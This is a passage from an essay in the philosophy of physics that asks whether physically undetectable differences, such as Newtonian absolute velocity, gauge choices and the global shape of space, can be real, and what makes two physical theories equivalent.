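so every acceleration would double. Distances would double too, so the planets would take as long as before to go round the sun, and a stone dropped from a tower would take as long as before to land. If only gravity affected how bodies move, nobody could discover the change. (In fact electrical forces and quantum mechanics determine the size of atoms, so the constants that govern them would have to change as well.)

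A believer in absolute size can also explain why the sleeper notices nothing, since everything, including the rulers, grew in proportions that left all comparisons unchanged. *Invariance, Interpretation, and Motivation* (Møller-Nielsen 2016) makes this point about absolute velocity. A Newtonian can say that nobody can measure it because Newton's laws are true and observers have access only to the relative distances and velocities of bodies. Identity is therefore not the only available explanation, and Spekkens's argument requires it to be the better one.

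Explaining indistinguishability by identity does have an advantage. A Newtonian has to accept as a bare fact that the laws don't depend on absolute velocity, since there could have been a drag force that did. If there is no absolute velocity, no law could depend on it. (Its absence may also be a bare fact, but the Newtonian has to accept two things: that absolute velocity exists and that the laws don't depend on it.) The advantage is greater where the older theory relies on a coincidence, as in Einstein's example of the magnet and the wire, where the older theory has two different causes that happen to produce exactly the same current.

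### Shadows in a cave

Spekkens adapts Plato's story of prisoners who have spent their lives in a cave and know objects only by their shadows on the wall. One prisoner suggests that the shadows come from three-dimensional objects. A second agrees, but adds that each object has a colour, which makes no difference to its shadow. The prisoners have never seen a solid shape or a colour, so a strict empiricist among them would dismiss both ideas. Leibniz's principle counts only against the colours. If a shadow changes from a circle to a rectangle and back, the first prisoner can explain the change by saying that a cylinder is turning, and adding that the cylinder is red explains nothing more about the shadow.

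Real objects have colours, so prisoners who followed the principle would reach a false conclusion. But the second prisoner's theory is also false, because it implies that colour has no observable effects, and anyone who got free and turned round would see some. The principle is a guide to which theories are plausible, so following it can still lead to a false theory.

A hollow ball is a harder case, because it casts the same shadow as a solid ball of the same size, whatever the direction of the light. The first prisoner's theory treats the two balls as different, so if nobody can ever observe anything but shadows, the principle seems to rule out any fact about what is inside an object. The prisoner can answer that balls sometimes break, and that hollow and solid balls leave pieces with different shadows. But some balls never break, and it would be odd to conclude that those are neither hollow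 nor solid.

### Implausible, not meaningless

In their 1987 paper on the hole argument, Earman and Norton linked this kind of reasoning to the verifiability criterion. They argued that people who regard spacetime as a thing in its own right must accept differences that no observation could reveal, and added that accepting them was "no longer unfashionable" after the criterion's demise. If Leibniz's principle depends on the criterion, the well-known objections to the criterion also count against the principle.

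Spekkens replies that the principle differs from verificationism. A verificationist holds that if no observation could distinguish a resting universe from a drifting one, it is meaningless to say that the universe is drifting. Spekkens holds only that a theory which treats the two as different is implausible. He points out that Einstein criticized ether theorists for failing to explain why two cases they treated as different look the same, not for talking nonsense.

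Leibniz's principle also differs from operationalism, the view that scientists should make claims only about the outcomes of experiments. Einstein thought that Mach and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald opposed atoms out of philosophical prejudice. Leibniz's principle would not have supported their opposition, because the number and arrangement of atoms in a gas affect what people can measure.

Anyone who defends the principle in this way counts explanatory power as a reason to believe a theory, and so rejects step 2 of the arbitrariness argument, the claim that only observable consequences bear on truth. The defense would not persuade van Fraassen, because he does not accept inference to the best explanation as a guide to unobservable things.

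### The electromagnetic potential

Physicists often calculate a magnetic field B from another quantity, the vector potential A, which assigns an arrow to every point of space. The field at a point depends on how much the arrows circulate around it, which physicists write as B = ∇ × A. Now take any smooth function χ that assigns a number to every point, as a map assigns heights. Its gradient ∇χ is a set of arrows that point uphill. A walker who goes round a closed route ends at the height where she started, so uphill arrows do not circulate, and adding them to A leaves the field unchanged:

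∇ × (A + ∇χ) = ∇ × A + ∇ × ∇χ = B + 0

For example, a uniform field of strength 1 pointing out of the page comes from either the potential (−y, 0) or the potential (0, x). They differ by the gradient of χ = xy. At the point x = 3, y = 2, the first potential is an arrow two units long pointing left, and the second is three units long and points up the page.

Changes of this kind are called gauge transformations. (If χ varies with time, the electric potential has to change too.) Roberts (2008) notes in *A Puzzle about Laws, Symmetries and Measurability* that they preserve the laws of electromagnetism and alter only the potentials, which nobody can measure. Spekkens thinks that someone who discovers this about classical electrodynamics should stop treating the vector potential as real and keep only the electric and magnetic fields.

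In quantum mechanics it is less clear what to keep. In 1959 Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm described an experiment in which a beam of electrons splits and passes on both sides of a long, thin coil. A current in the coil produces a magnetic field inside it but practically none outside, and the electrons never go inside. When the two halves of the beam meet again, they form a pattern of bright and dark bands. According to quantum mechanics, the potential along each path shifts the phase of the electron's wave, and the difference between the two paths is

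(q/ħ) ∮ A · dl = qΦ/ħ

where q is the electron's charge, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the integral adds up the potential along a loop round the coil. Φ is the magnetic flux, which is the strength of the field in the coil multiplied by the coil's cross-section. With a coil one micrometre in radius and a field of 0.66 millitesla, the phase difference is about π, and the bright and dark bands change places. In 1986 Akira Tonomura's group observed the shift with a ring-shaped magnet inside a superconductor that kept the field away from the electrons.

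The experiment doesn't reveal χ, because adding ∇χ contributes nothing to the total round a closed loop. So the principle still doesn't support the view that one choice of χ is the true one. But the experiment makes it harder to say that only the fields are real, since the field is zero everywhere the electrons go. Perhaps the field inside the coil affects them at a distance. Perhaps A is real, and there is a true χ that nobody can discover. Or perhaps the real quantity is the phase round a whole loop, called a holonomy, which doesn't belong to any single point of space.

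Dewar (2019), in *Sophistication about Symmetries*, points out that the holonomies around all loops determine everything that gauge transformations leave unchanged. But he says it is an open question whether anyone can write equations for holonomies alone that would replace the usual theory. So physicists can know that the choice of χ is surplus without knowing what is real instead.

Someone in this position might follow Nolland (2025), who recommends in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* believing in the well-supported features that all the empirically equivalent formulations share and treating the rest as provisional. For electrons and coils, that means believing in the phase difference and leaving open what produces it. This is more cautious than Spekkens's position because it does not require denying that there is a true χ.

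### Does the inference need a replacement theory?

Møller-Nielsen distinguishes two views of symmetries. On the interpretational view, once physicists know that a symmetry relates two situations, they may treat them as one, even if nobody can yet describe what the two have in common. Dewar defended a view of this kind in his earlier paper on symmetries and the philosophy of language. On the motivational view, which Møller-Nielsen supports, a symmetry only gives physicists a motive to look for a clear account of the shared ontology, and they must treat the situations as different until they have one.

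Suppose a follower of Newton denies that absolute velocity is real but changes nothing else in the theory. Newton understood absolute acceleration as a change in absolute velocity, and used it to explain why water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket. If there is no absolute velocity, it is unclear what is changing when the water accelerates. Møller-Nielsen says that someone who makes only this change leaves it "simply opaque" what the world is really like.

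Physicists now have a way to keep absolute acceleration without absolute velocity, called Galilean spacetime. On a graph with time running up the page and position running across it, a body at rest is a vertical line, a body in steady motion is a slanted line, and an accelerating body is a curve. Newton's absolute space singles out vertical lines as absolute rest. Galilean spacetime drops that distinction but keeps the one between straight lines and curves. A boost changes the slant of every line by the same amount but doesn't affect whether a line is straight or curved. The particles of water in a spinning bucket follow curves, so their acceleration is real although they have no absolute velocity.

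Newton did not know of this alternative. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, argues that it was therefore rational for him to believe in absolute velocity, even though he knew it was undetectable. The only other view he knew was that space is nothing but relations between bodies, and he had good reason to think the bucket experiment refuted it.

Spekkens's defence of the principle seems to favour Møller-Nielsen. An explanation can't be the best one available until somebody can state it, and "there is no absolute velocity" does not by itself explain what happens in the bucket. A defender of the interpretational view could reply that people often learn that a story is false before they learn the truth, as a detective may establish that an alibi is a lie without knowing where the suspect was. But the detective has independent evidence, such as a witness, whereas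 nobody has observed anything that conflicts with absolute velocity.

Finding a replacement may take more than one attempt. In Newtonian gravity, a universe that accelerates uniformly in a suitable gravitational field looks the same from inside as one at rest with no such field. Moving to Galilean spacetime doesn't remove the difference between these two universes. To remove it, physicists have to replace the gravitational field with curved spacetime, as in the version of Newtonian gravity that Earman discusses.

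Møller-Nielsen does not ask for a new formulation in cases like Leibniz's shifted universe. If everything were three metres to the left, the same pattern would occupy different points of space. Someone who believes space exists can treat the two arrangements as one, without rewriting any equations, by denying that a point has an identity apart from its place in the pattern. Two gauge-related potentials differ in the pattern itself, since their arrows have different lengths and directions, so he thinks a new formulation is necessary in that case.

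Read and Møller-Nielsen (2018), in *Motivating dualities*, extend the argument to dualities, in which a translation connects two theories that may look very different. They question the common practice of treating the two as identical from the outset. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) objects that their distinction describes interpreters' attitudes but not the reasons for them. But Møller-Nielsen does give a reason in the Newtonian case: absolute space explains things that would need another explanation without it.

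### Removing surplus structure or reinterpreting it

Dewar distinguishes two ways to improve a theory once physicists know what is surplus. His simplest example is a world that contains only gloves, each left-handed or right-handed. The theory of this world has a symmetry that exchanges left and right. What he calls reduction is to describe only which gloves match, without mentioning left or right. What he calls sophistication is to keep two kinds of handedness but deny that there is any fact about which kind in one possible world is the same as a given kind in another. Exchanging left and right then does not produce a different world.

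One drawback of reduction is that facts that followed from definitions may have to be added as laws. If glove 1 matches glove 2 and glove 2 matches glove 3, then glove 1 matches glove 3. In the original theory, this is true by definition, because matching means having the same handedness. The reduced theory has no handedness, so it needs an extra law to guarantee the same result. Similarly, an electric field that does not vary with time never circulates around a point. This follows automatically if physicists define the field as the slope of a potential, but if they remove the potential, they have to add it as a law. Dewar grants that people may disagree about how much this matters.

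Sophistication keeps the definitions and the explanations that depend on them. In electromagnetism, it keeps the potential but treats any two potentials related by a gauge transformation as having the same structure. That structure determines all the holonomies, so a physicist can describe the Aharonov–Bohm effect without finding separate equations for the holonomies.

A physicist can also take a shortcut by keeping the old mathematical objects and declaring that those related by a symmetry count as the same. Dewar thinks this is legitimate but concedes that it might seem "far too easy", and that it may give less insight than a direct description of the new structure. *Same-diff?* (2021) argues that such a declaration does not identify what the symmetry-related models have in common. This is Møller-Nielsen's complaint again, and it seems right if the aim is to describe what exists, because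 listing the changes that make no difference does not describe what stays the same.

The distinction between reduction and sophistication is in dispute. March and Read (2025), in *What is this sophistication thing anyway?*, think that nobody had stated it clearly and in full generality, and propose treating both as relations between an old theory and a new one. Bradley and Weatherall (2026), in *We Have Never Been Sophisticated*, argue that the distinction, as Dewar draws it, has no physical or philosophical importance.

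### From symmetry to undetectability

It is not obvious why a symmetry of the laws should be a guide to what exists. Dasgupta thinks the reason has to involve detection. He argues that if the laws are complete and a symmetry alters some feature, nobody can detect that feature, and other things being equal, people should prefer a theory without it. He rejects the common answer that anything a symmetry alters is redundant, because absolute velocity does make a difference in Newton's theory. A body's absolute velocity now helps to determine its absolute velocity a minute from now, though it makes no difference to what people can detect.

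He calls a feature undetectable if it is physically impossible for it to affect anyone's senses. Electrons are detectable, since they can affect a dial or a screen that somebody looks at.

For this argument to work, a symmetry must preserve how things look as well as the laws, and Dasgupta requires both. A universe with one particle at rest and a universe with ten particles moving under gravity both obey Newton's laws, so a rule that swaps these two universes and leaves all others alone preserves the laws. Yet nobody would conclude from this that the two universes are the same.

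As a result, mathematics alone cannot establish that something is a symmetry. We may need a theory of perception to find out whether people would notice if every mass doubled and the gravitational constant changed to compensate.

Roberts asked why the changes that preserve a theory's laws also preserve every quantity that people can measure. Dasgupta thinks this question no longer arises once a symmetry is defined as a change that preserves both. This reply seems inadequate, because the definition settles which changes count as symmetries but doesn't explain why the boosts, which preserve Newton's laws, also leave every measurement unchanged.

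The philosopher David Baker suggested a difficulty to Dasgupta involving two imaginary kinds of particle, Aons and Bons, that behave differently only in certain rare conditions. Replacing an Aon that never enters those conditions with a Bon would make no observable difference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the particle is neither. Dasgupta answers that the objection to undetectable features applies only to those that nobody can define in terms of detectable ones. Being an Aon that never enters the conditions can be defined this way, because people can detect both Aons and the conditions. Absolute velocity can't be, so the objection still applies to it.

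The same amendment handles the hollow ball that never breaks, since hollowness is detectable in other balls. Spekkens could reach a similar result by saying that two situations are distinguishable in principle if a test would tell them apart, even if nobody carries it out.

### Maudlin's objection

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, thinks undetectable facts should make people "at least uncomfortable" and that, other things being equal, a theory without them is better. But he does not think they rule a theory out. "Man is not a measure of all things", he writes, and he sees no reason to expect that humans can observe every real property.

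Spekkens replies that a difference is undetectable in principle only if no person, alien, machine or other physical system in the universe could register it. The principle therefore doesn't depend on human powers in particular. He follows the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that the laws of physics set the only limits on what people could eventually do. These limits apply even when the universe contains no observers.

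This answers Maudlin if his worry is about the weakness of human senses. But he could restate the objection without mentioning humans by asking why every real property should be able to leave a trace on some physical system. Spekkens would then have to rely on the claim that identity is the best explanation, and how good an explanation is depends on the alternatives.

If a rival theory lacks the undetectable feature and is otherwise as good, Maudlin and Spekkens will both choose the rival. If there is no such rival, Maudlin would keep the old theory, while Spekkens's rule is to reject and replace it. If Spekkens means only that physicists should look for something better, Maudlin can agree. If he means that they should stop believing the theory at once, then Newton should have given up his mechanics in 1687, when he had no other theory that could explain both the bucket and the orbits of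 the planets.

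## Can a difference be undetectable and still real?

Maudlin and Spekkens disagree about what physicists should do with an undetectable fact, but both assume that absolute velocity is such a fact in Newton's theory. Since 2020 several philosophers have asked whether a device in a Newtonian universe could measure it after all. The answer depends largely on what counts as a measurement.

### A speedometer for absolute velocity

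Roberts imagines a speedometer meant to show its own absolute speed with a needle on a dial. Suppose it correctly reads 20 metres per second. If the whole universe had been moving 10 metres per second faster in the same direction, the laws would be the same, the device would be in the same working order, and the needle would point to the same mark. The device would then read 20 while travelling at 30, so the laws do not guarantee that it reads correctly.

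Roberts thinks such a guarantee is part of the concept of measurement. He also assumes that a boost cannot break the device or change its reading, which he admits needs a separate defence. To defend it, he imagines that Sally has an organ that senses her absolute speed, and that she writes the result in a letter to Harry. In a boosted universe the ink marks would be the same, but the letter would be false. Sally could therefore perceive something that she could not reliably put in a letter, although letters would work for everything else. People are not like that, because they can in principle write down whatever they can perceive.

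In 2020 Ben Middleton and Sebastián Murgueitio Ramírez objected that Roberts demands too much of a measuring device. Under the laws of physics, the mercury in a sound thermometer could jump through a chance fluctuation, but nobody concludes from this that thermometers don't measure temperature. They proposed that a device measures a quantity if its reading is correct and would still have been correct if the quantity had been different. Their example was a car on a road. *Symmetries and Measurements* (Murgueitio Ramírez 2024) retells it with a train on a railway that is always at absolute rest.

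The train has an ordinary speedometer, which reads 20 when the train moves at 20 metres per second. If the train had been moving at 30, the track would still have been at rest and the speedometer would have read 30. By the proposed standard, the speedometer measures absolute velocity, although it responds only to the train's motion along the track.

The speedometer fails the same standard if we imagine a boost instead, because it would still read 20 with the train moving at 30 and the track at 10. Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez answer that nobody judges other instruments this way. A doctor deciding whether a thermometer would have shown a fever imagines a hotter patient, not a universe in which everything is hotter.

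Jacobs (2020), in *Absolute Velocities Are Unmeasurable*, rejects both this standard for measurement and the conclusion that absolute velocity can be measured. According to later accounts of his argument, he adds the requirement that the reading stay the same in nearby situations where the quantity keeps its actual value. The speedometer fails this requirement, because it would read 15 if the train kept its absolute velocity of 20 while the track moved at 5 in the same direction. He also argues that the boosted universe is the closest alternative, because it looks exactly like the original.

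Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez (2022), in *Absolute velocities are measurable*, reply that moving the track is a large change in a universe where it has always been at rest. They suspect that anyone who calls the change small has already decided that absolute velocity is unmeasurable. They also deny that the closest alternative is always the one most like the original overall, citing an example from the philosopher Kit Fine: if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a war, even though a history in which the button failed would be more like ours.

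Judgments of similarity seem unable to settle this, since each side ranks universes in a way that fits its view of what the speedometer does. But Roberts's argument can withstand the thermometer objection without them. Luc (2023), in *The Unmeasurability of Absolute Velocities*, notes that we could require a device to be right in most of the situations the laws allow. Thermometers would meet this requirement because large fluctuations are rare, but the speedometer would not, because for every universe in which it is right there are infinitely many boosted ones in which it is wrong.

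### What the passengers could know

Luc calls the standards of Middleton, Murgueitio Ramírez and Jacobs externalist, because they depend only on how the device is related to the quantity, whether or not anyone knows about that relation. She defends the internalist condition that people measure a quantity only if they can also give reasons, based ultimately on observation, for thinking that the reading depends on the quantity in the right way.

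Suppose someone lowers a tape measure from a balcony to the ground, which happens to be at sea level. The tape gives the balcony's height above the sea, but no one can use it to find that height without a reason to think the ground is at sea level. A surveyor could supply that reason, but no surveyor could tell the passengers on the train that the track is at absolute rest.

Luc uses the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer to explain how such reasons arise. People began by feeling that some things were hotter than others. They then built instruments that showed which of two things was hotter, and later added numerical scales. Each stage could correct the one before, but the process had to start from a difference people could observe. It cannot start for absolute velocity, because universes that differ only in absolute velocity look the same.

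Murgueitio Ramírez objects that the passengers do observe a difference between a parked train and a moving one. He adds that they might have good reasons to think the track is at rest, just as intelligent people once had reasons to think the earth was. But their observations would have been the same if the track had been moving at any steady velocity, and anyone who understood Newton's laws could work this out. They would then need another kind of reason, such as simplicity, to think the track is at rest. Someone who accepts step 2 of the arbitrariness argument, that only observable consequences bear on truth, should therefore side with Luc.

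Even if the speedometer measures absolute velocity, it doesn't help us choose between TN(0) and TN(v). Middleton and Murgueitio Ramírez accept that boosted universes are observationally indistinguishable. Murgueitio Ramírez also distinguishes measuring absolute velocity with the help of something outside, such as the track, from detecting it inside a sealed spaceship, which he agrees seems impossible. The universe as a whole is like the sealed spaceship, because there is nothing outside it to measure against.

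### Is the usual argument circular?

Manero, Muciño and Okon (2026), in *On the detection of absolute velocity in a Newtonian universe*, question whether absolute velocity is undetectable, which the others take for granted. The usual argument is that boosts leave all relative positions and velocities unchanged, so nobody could notice one. This assumes that every measurement result is stored in relative quantities, such as the angle of a needle on a dial. Manero et al. ask why an absolute velocity couldn't store a result too, if absolute velocities are as real as needle positions.

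They illustrate this with a collision between two perfectly elastic balls on a line. If a ball S with velocity v_S hits a ball M with velocity v_M, then M's velocity afterwards is

v_M′ = [(m_M − m_S) v_M + 2m_S v_S] / (m_M + m_S)

where m_M and m_S are the masses. If the masses are equal, this reduces to v_M′ = v_S. A ball moving at 5 metres per second strikes one at rest, which then moves off at 5. If the universe were also drifting at 3 in the same direction, the first ball would arrive at 8 and the second would leave at 8. In both cases M's final absolute velocity is a correct record of S's earlier one, even though the force between the balls depends only on relative quantities. (If the masses are unequal, one must know M's initial velocity as well.)

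Manero and colleagues claim only that Newton's laws and absolute space do not by themselves imply that absolute velocity is undetectable, and they are right. Roberts had already pointed out that the laws contain no concept of measurement, so an argument about what people can measure must also include a premise about observers.

But a premise about observers does not make the argument circular. Somebody has to read the record in the second ball to use it, and letting that ball hit a third only moves the record to the third ball's absolute velocity. If all forces depend on relative quantities, a drift of the whole universe never affects the distance between any two particles, so it can't move a needle on a dial or change an ink mark. A woman who somehow felt the drift would say and write the same things whatever its speed and direction.

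Manero and colleagues object to Roberts that facts about human communication belong to our universe, not to Newton's. But the arbitrariness argument is about people who weigh evidence, which they do by remembering, calculating and comparing notes. If these activities consist entirely of matter in certain arrangements and relative motions, nobody can use absolute velocity as evidence. This premise could be false of some strange creature, so it does not simply restate the conclusion. The charge of circularity succeeds against anyone who thinks the laws alone make absolute velocity undetectable, but Newton would still have had no evidence for TN(0).

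Muciño Gómez (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *Topics on Foundations of Physics*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of this work. He suggests that anything a theory posits is detectable in principle according to that theory, unless somebody adds a rule against detecting it. If so, every supposed case of different ontologies that no observation could distinguish would rest on circular reasoning, step 1 of the arbitrariness argument would be false, and Leibniz's principle would have nothing to apply to. But the collision shows only that one proof of undetectability needs an extra premise, so the general claim that everything real is detectable needs a separate argument.

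### A ship beyond the horizon

Some things we will never detect are surely real. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gives the example of a spaceship sent to colonise a distant galaxy cluster. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the ship eventually gets so far away that no signal it sends from there can ever reach the earth.

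If distances between galaxies grow in proportion to e^(Ht), where H is a constant rate, light that leaves the ship now can cover at most

c ∫₀^∞ e^(−Ht) dt = c / H

measured in today's distances, where c is the speed of light. At the rate that cosmologists expect in the far future, this is about 17 billion light years. Light from a ship further away than that never arrives, because the remaining distance grows too fast.

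In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky argues that it would be silly to think the ship vanishes when it crosses this horizon. The laws we use to explain everything nearby imply that it goes on existing, and someone who thinks otherwise has to add a law that makes things vanish. Yudkowsky measures a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would simulate it, and each extra bit halves the theory's initial probability. Adding a law makes the program longer, but adding a billion galaxies that obey the same equations does not.

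By this measure, stating an absolute velocity v to 20 binary digits in each of three directions takes 60 bits, which divides the probability by about a billion billion without improving any prediction. A Newtonian who says only that v has some value avoids this penalty, but must still posit a standard of absolute rest that the predictions don't require. Anyone who accepts step 2 will reject this use of simplicity.

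Leibniz's principle gives no reason to doubt that the ship exists. Spekkens counts a difference as undetectable only if no physical system anywhere could register it. If the captain turns left or right after crossing the horizon, nobody on earth could ever find out which, but the passengers could, and a compass on board could register the turn. By the same standard, a theory in which ships vanish at the horizon is not empirically equivalent to ordinary physics.

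### Events that left no trace

Yudkowsky's example in *The Fabric of Real Things* is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. No one will ever be able to test this, but he thinks it is false, not meaningless. He proposes that a statement can be true or false if it is about something we can reach by following causes and effects, forwards or backwards. We can reach the lost ship this way because we saw the shipyard that built it.

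The drift of the whole universe fails this test because it affects only its own later value. But a rule about which statements can be true or false is closer to the positivists' theory of meaning than to Leibniz's principle.

A less fanciful example is the last meal of a dinosaur that left behind a single tooth. In Newton's physics no event is completely lost, because the exact positions and velocities of all particles today determine where they were at every earlier time. The traces of the meal still exist but are too scattered for anyone to collect. If the laws involve chance, two different pasts might lead to exactly the same present, so the meal could have left no trace today. But an animal standing nearby would have seen what the dinosaur ate. So the principle does not count against lost past events, as long as "could observe" includes what an observer could have seen at the time.

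Biology implies that the dinosaur had a last meal, though not what it was. Newton's theory likewise implies that the solar system has some absolute velocity, though not which. So besides asking whether a theory implies the hidden fact, we have to ask whether we need the part of the theory that implies it. We need meals to explain the tooth, but we don't need absolute velocity to explain the planets or the bucket, because Galilean spacetime explains both without it. To remove the last meal from the theory, we would need a rule that events happen only if their traces survive, which would make what happened in the Cretaceous depend on later erosion.

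### Universes that look the same to everyone inside

Earman's example of the shape of the universe is harder for Leibniz's principle. Take a universe with one dimension of space, which closes up into a circle. Suppose its circumference at time t is 2π cosh t, in units where the speed of light is 1, so that it shrinks to a minimum and then grows ever faster. Light crosses an angle of 1/cosh t per unit of time, and over the whole of history it covers

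∫₋∞^∞ dt / cosh t = π

which is half the circle. An observer can therefore see almost halfway round in each direction, but never sees the same galaxy on both sides. Now unroll the circle into an infinite line on which the same galaxies repeat over and over. Nobody on the line can see far enough to find a repetition, so every observer sees exactly what a counterpart on the circle sees.

The philosopher of physics David Malament studied such pairs in 1977. In 2009 Manchak proved that nearly every universe allowed by general relativity has a similar partner. He cuts many copies of a universe in places that particular observers never see and joins the copies along the cuts. Every observer in the original then has a double in the new universe who has seen exactly the same things. The reverse need not hold, because someone near a join might see something that nobody in the original ever sees.

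Einstein's equations allow both the circle and the line, and no measurement in either universe could reveal which one it was made in. According to general relativity they are still different, because the circle contains finitely many galaxies and the line infinitely many. Leibniz's principle, as Spekkens states it, therefore counts against general relativity, even though he credits the principle with helping Einstein find that theory.

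Norton remarks that all the observers together could determine the shape. If their combined records count as an observation, the circle and the line are distinguishable. But no physical system could gather those records, so counting them as an observation conflicts with Spekkens's reply to Maudlin. Someone would also have to count the observers, because on the line each record has infinitely many identical copies, and the contents of the records alone would not be enough to tell the two shapes apart.

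It would be better to ask what happens when physicists remove the disputed fact. Removing absolute velocity gave them the simpler Galilean spacetime. To remove the shape of space, they would need a theory that describes the region each observer can see but contains no fact about how the regions fit together. It is hard to see how that could be simpler than one spacetime that obeys Einstein's equations everywhere. (Simplicity might still favour the circle over the line, where the exact repetition looks like an enormous coincidence.)

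Universes that expand more slowly are also a problem for such a theory. The same equations allow a small closed universe in which light does get all the way round, so its inhabitants could see one galaxy in two opposite directions. Astronomers have searched the oldest light in our sky for repeated patterns of this kind and found none. People could therefore observe the shape of space in some of the universes general relativity allows, but nobody inside a universe that obeys Newton's laws could detect that universe's absolute velocity.

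A defender of Leibniz's principle could restrict it to features that would not be revealed in any situation the theory allows. This would resemble Dasgupta's exception for particles that differ only in rare conditions. The restricted principle would still count against absolute velocity, but not against the shape of space. However, it is weaker than the rule Spekkens states, because it allows two universes to differ in ways that nothing in either could detect.

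## What must match before two formulations count as one theory?

Leibniz's principle applies to pairs of situations within one theory, such as a universe at rest and a universe in motion. The identical rivals response applies to pairs of whole theories, so its defenders have to say what must match besides the predictions for two theories to count as one.

A theory translated into another language is still the same theory, but it is harder to say whether Joseph-Louis Lagrange's mechanics of 1788 is the same theory as Newton's. Newton calculated a body's motion from the forces on it, while Lagrange used a single function related to the energy of the whole system. In standard cases the two methods give the same motions. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall 2018) uses this example to introduce the criteria for equivalence that philosophers have proposed since the 1970s.

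### Defining each theory's terms in the other

Glymour proposed in 1970 that two theories are equivalent only if we can define all the terms of each using the terms of the other. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, illustrate this with group theory, a branch of algebra that covers the addition of whole numbers. One formulation has terms for adding and for zero. Another has terms for adding and for the opposite of a number (the opposite of 3 is −3), but none for zero. In the first, we can define the opposite of x as the number y for which x + y = 0. In the second, we can define zero as the number that makes no difference when added to anything.

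If we add each definition to the axioms of the formulation that lacked the term, both formulations have all three terms, and exactly the same statements follow from each. Logicians call such theories definitionally equivalent.

This is stricter than Quine's renaming test. Suppose P and Q are unobservable properties. One theory is that exactly one thing exists and it has both P and Q. Another is that exactly one thing exists and it has P. Replacing "P" with "P and Q" turns the second theory into the first, so the pair passes Quine's test. But the second theory leaves open whether the thing has Q. Barrett and Halvorson also give a pair of theories that passes Quine's test in one direction and fails it in the other.

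TN(0) and TN(v) are equivalent by Glymour's criterion only if "absolute velocity" means something different in each, and we cannot determine by logic whether it does.

### Comparing models and the relations between them

Physicists seldom write their theories as axioms in formal logic, so Glymour adapted his criterion to models. A model here is a mathematical description of one situation that a theory allows. Two theories are equivalent only if each model of one determines exactly one model of the other with the same observable content, and translating back returns the original model.

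Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, objects that two formulations of classical electromagnetism, one using fields and the other using potentials, fail this test. A field does not determine a unique potential, because gauge transformations change the potential but leave the field unchanged. Physicists still use the two formulations interchangeably, because they take potentials that give the same field to represent the same situation.

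Weatherall's alternative builds on an idea of Halvorson's. In *What scientific theories could not be*, Halvorson (2011) argued that treating a theory as just a collection of models equates some theories that differ and separates some that are equivalent. To avoid this, we can also include how the models are related. Mathematicians call the result a category. Its objects are the models, and its arrows are ways of turning one model into another while preserving whatever matters in the theory.

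Two theories are categorically equivalent if there is a translation from the models of the first to the models of the second that meets two conditions. The arrows between any two models of the first theory must correspond one to one with the arrows between their translations. And every model of the second theory must either be the translation of some model of the first or have a reversible arrow to such a translation. Weatherall adds that the translation must preserve everything observable.

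Suppose two theories describe a circuit with three points. The first gives the voltage at each point, and the second gives only the differences between neighbouring points. Voltages of 0, 9 and 12 translate into differences of 9 and 3, and so do voltages of 100, 109 and 112. In the second theory, the model with differences 9 and 3 has a single arrow, which runs from the model to itself and changes nothing. If an arrow in the first theory has to keep every voltage the same, no arrow runs from 0, 9, 12 to 100, 109, 112, so the theories are not equivalent. But if raising every voltage by the same amount also counts as an arrow, exactly one arrow runs from the first set of voltages to the second, and the theories are equivalent.

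Weatherall proves a similar result for electromagnetism. The field and potential formulations are categorically equivalent if gauge transformations count as arrows, and not otherwise.

The criterion may be too loose. *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology* (2024) also requires the theories to agree about which situations are possible before their dynamical laws apply. The field and potential formulations of electromagnetism fail this requirement. The field formulation allows magnetic charges until a law excludes them, but the potential formulation cannot represent them at all, because a field of the form ∇ × A never spreads out from a point.

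Another worry is that we could replace every model with a point with no internal structure and copy the original arrows between the points. The two categories would be equivalent, though a collection of points is hardly a physical theory. In *Definable categorical equivalence*, Laurenz Hudetz therefore proposes a criterion that also considers the models' internal structure. Weatherall doubts that this is a problem for well-chosen categories, since the arrows sometimes contain enough information to reconstruct that structure.

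### Gravity as a force and gravity as curvature

In the usual modern form of Newton's theory, matter produces a gravitational potential φ, which assigns a number to every point of space. It obeys Poisson's equation,

∇²φ = 4πGρ

where ρ is the density of matter and ∇²φ measures how far φ at a point lies below its average nearby. Bodies accelerate in the direction in which φ falls most steeply:

d²x/dt² = −∇φ

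Near the ground φ rises by 9.8 units for every metre of height, so a dropped stone accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared.

In the 1920s Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed a version with no potential and no gravitational force. Moving the last term to the other side gives

d²x/dt² + ∇φ = 0

The equation for the straightest path in a curved space also has this form, with an acceleration plus a term that depends on the geometry. In Cartan's version, ∇φ becomes that geometrical term. On a graph of height against time, a ball thrown upwards traces a parabola. In the first version gravity pushes the ball off a straight path, while in Cartan's the parabola is itself the straightest path, much as a great circle is on a globe. Spacetime is curved, but space at any one moment is still flat. Poisson's equation becomes one that relates the curvature to the density of matter.

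Andrzej Trautman proved in 1965 that every model of the force version corresponds to exactly one model of the curved version, with the same matter and the same paths. But every curved model that meets certain conditions corresponds to more than one force model.

To see why, take any motion that obeys the force version and give everything an extra acceleration b, so that x becomes x′ = x + ½bt². The potential moves along with the matter, and

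d²x′/dt² = −∇φ + b = −∇(φ − b·x′)

The new motion therefore obeys the same law with the potential φ − b·x′. The extra term varies linearly with position, so its Laplacian (∇²) is zero and Poisson's equation still holds with the same matter. If b is 2 metres per second squared, a stone that accelerated at 3 now accelerates at 5, and one that accelerated at 1 now accelerates at 3, so the difference between their accelerations is still 2. This is Newton's sixth corollary in modern notation, and b may vary with time if it is the same everywhere at each moment.

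The curvature depends only on how the gravitational acceleration varies from place to place, and adding the same b everywhere does not change that variation. The two potentials therefore give the same curved spacetime. Since we cannot work back from the curved spacetime to a single potential, the version with a potential and the version with curved spacetime are different theories by Glymour's criterion.

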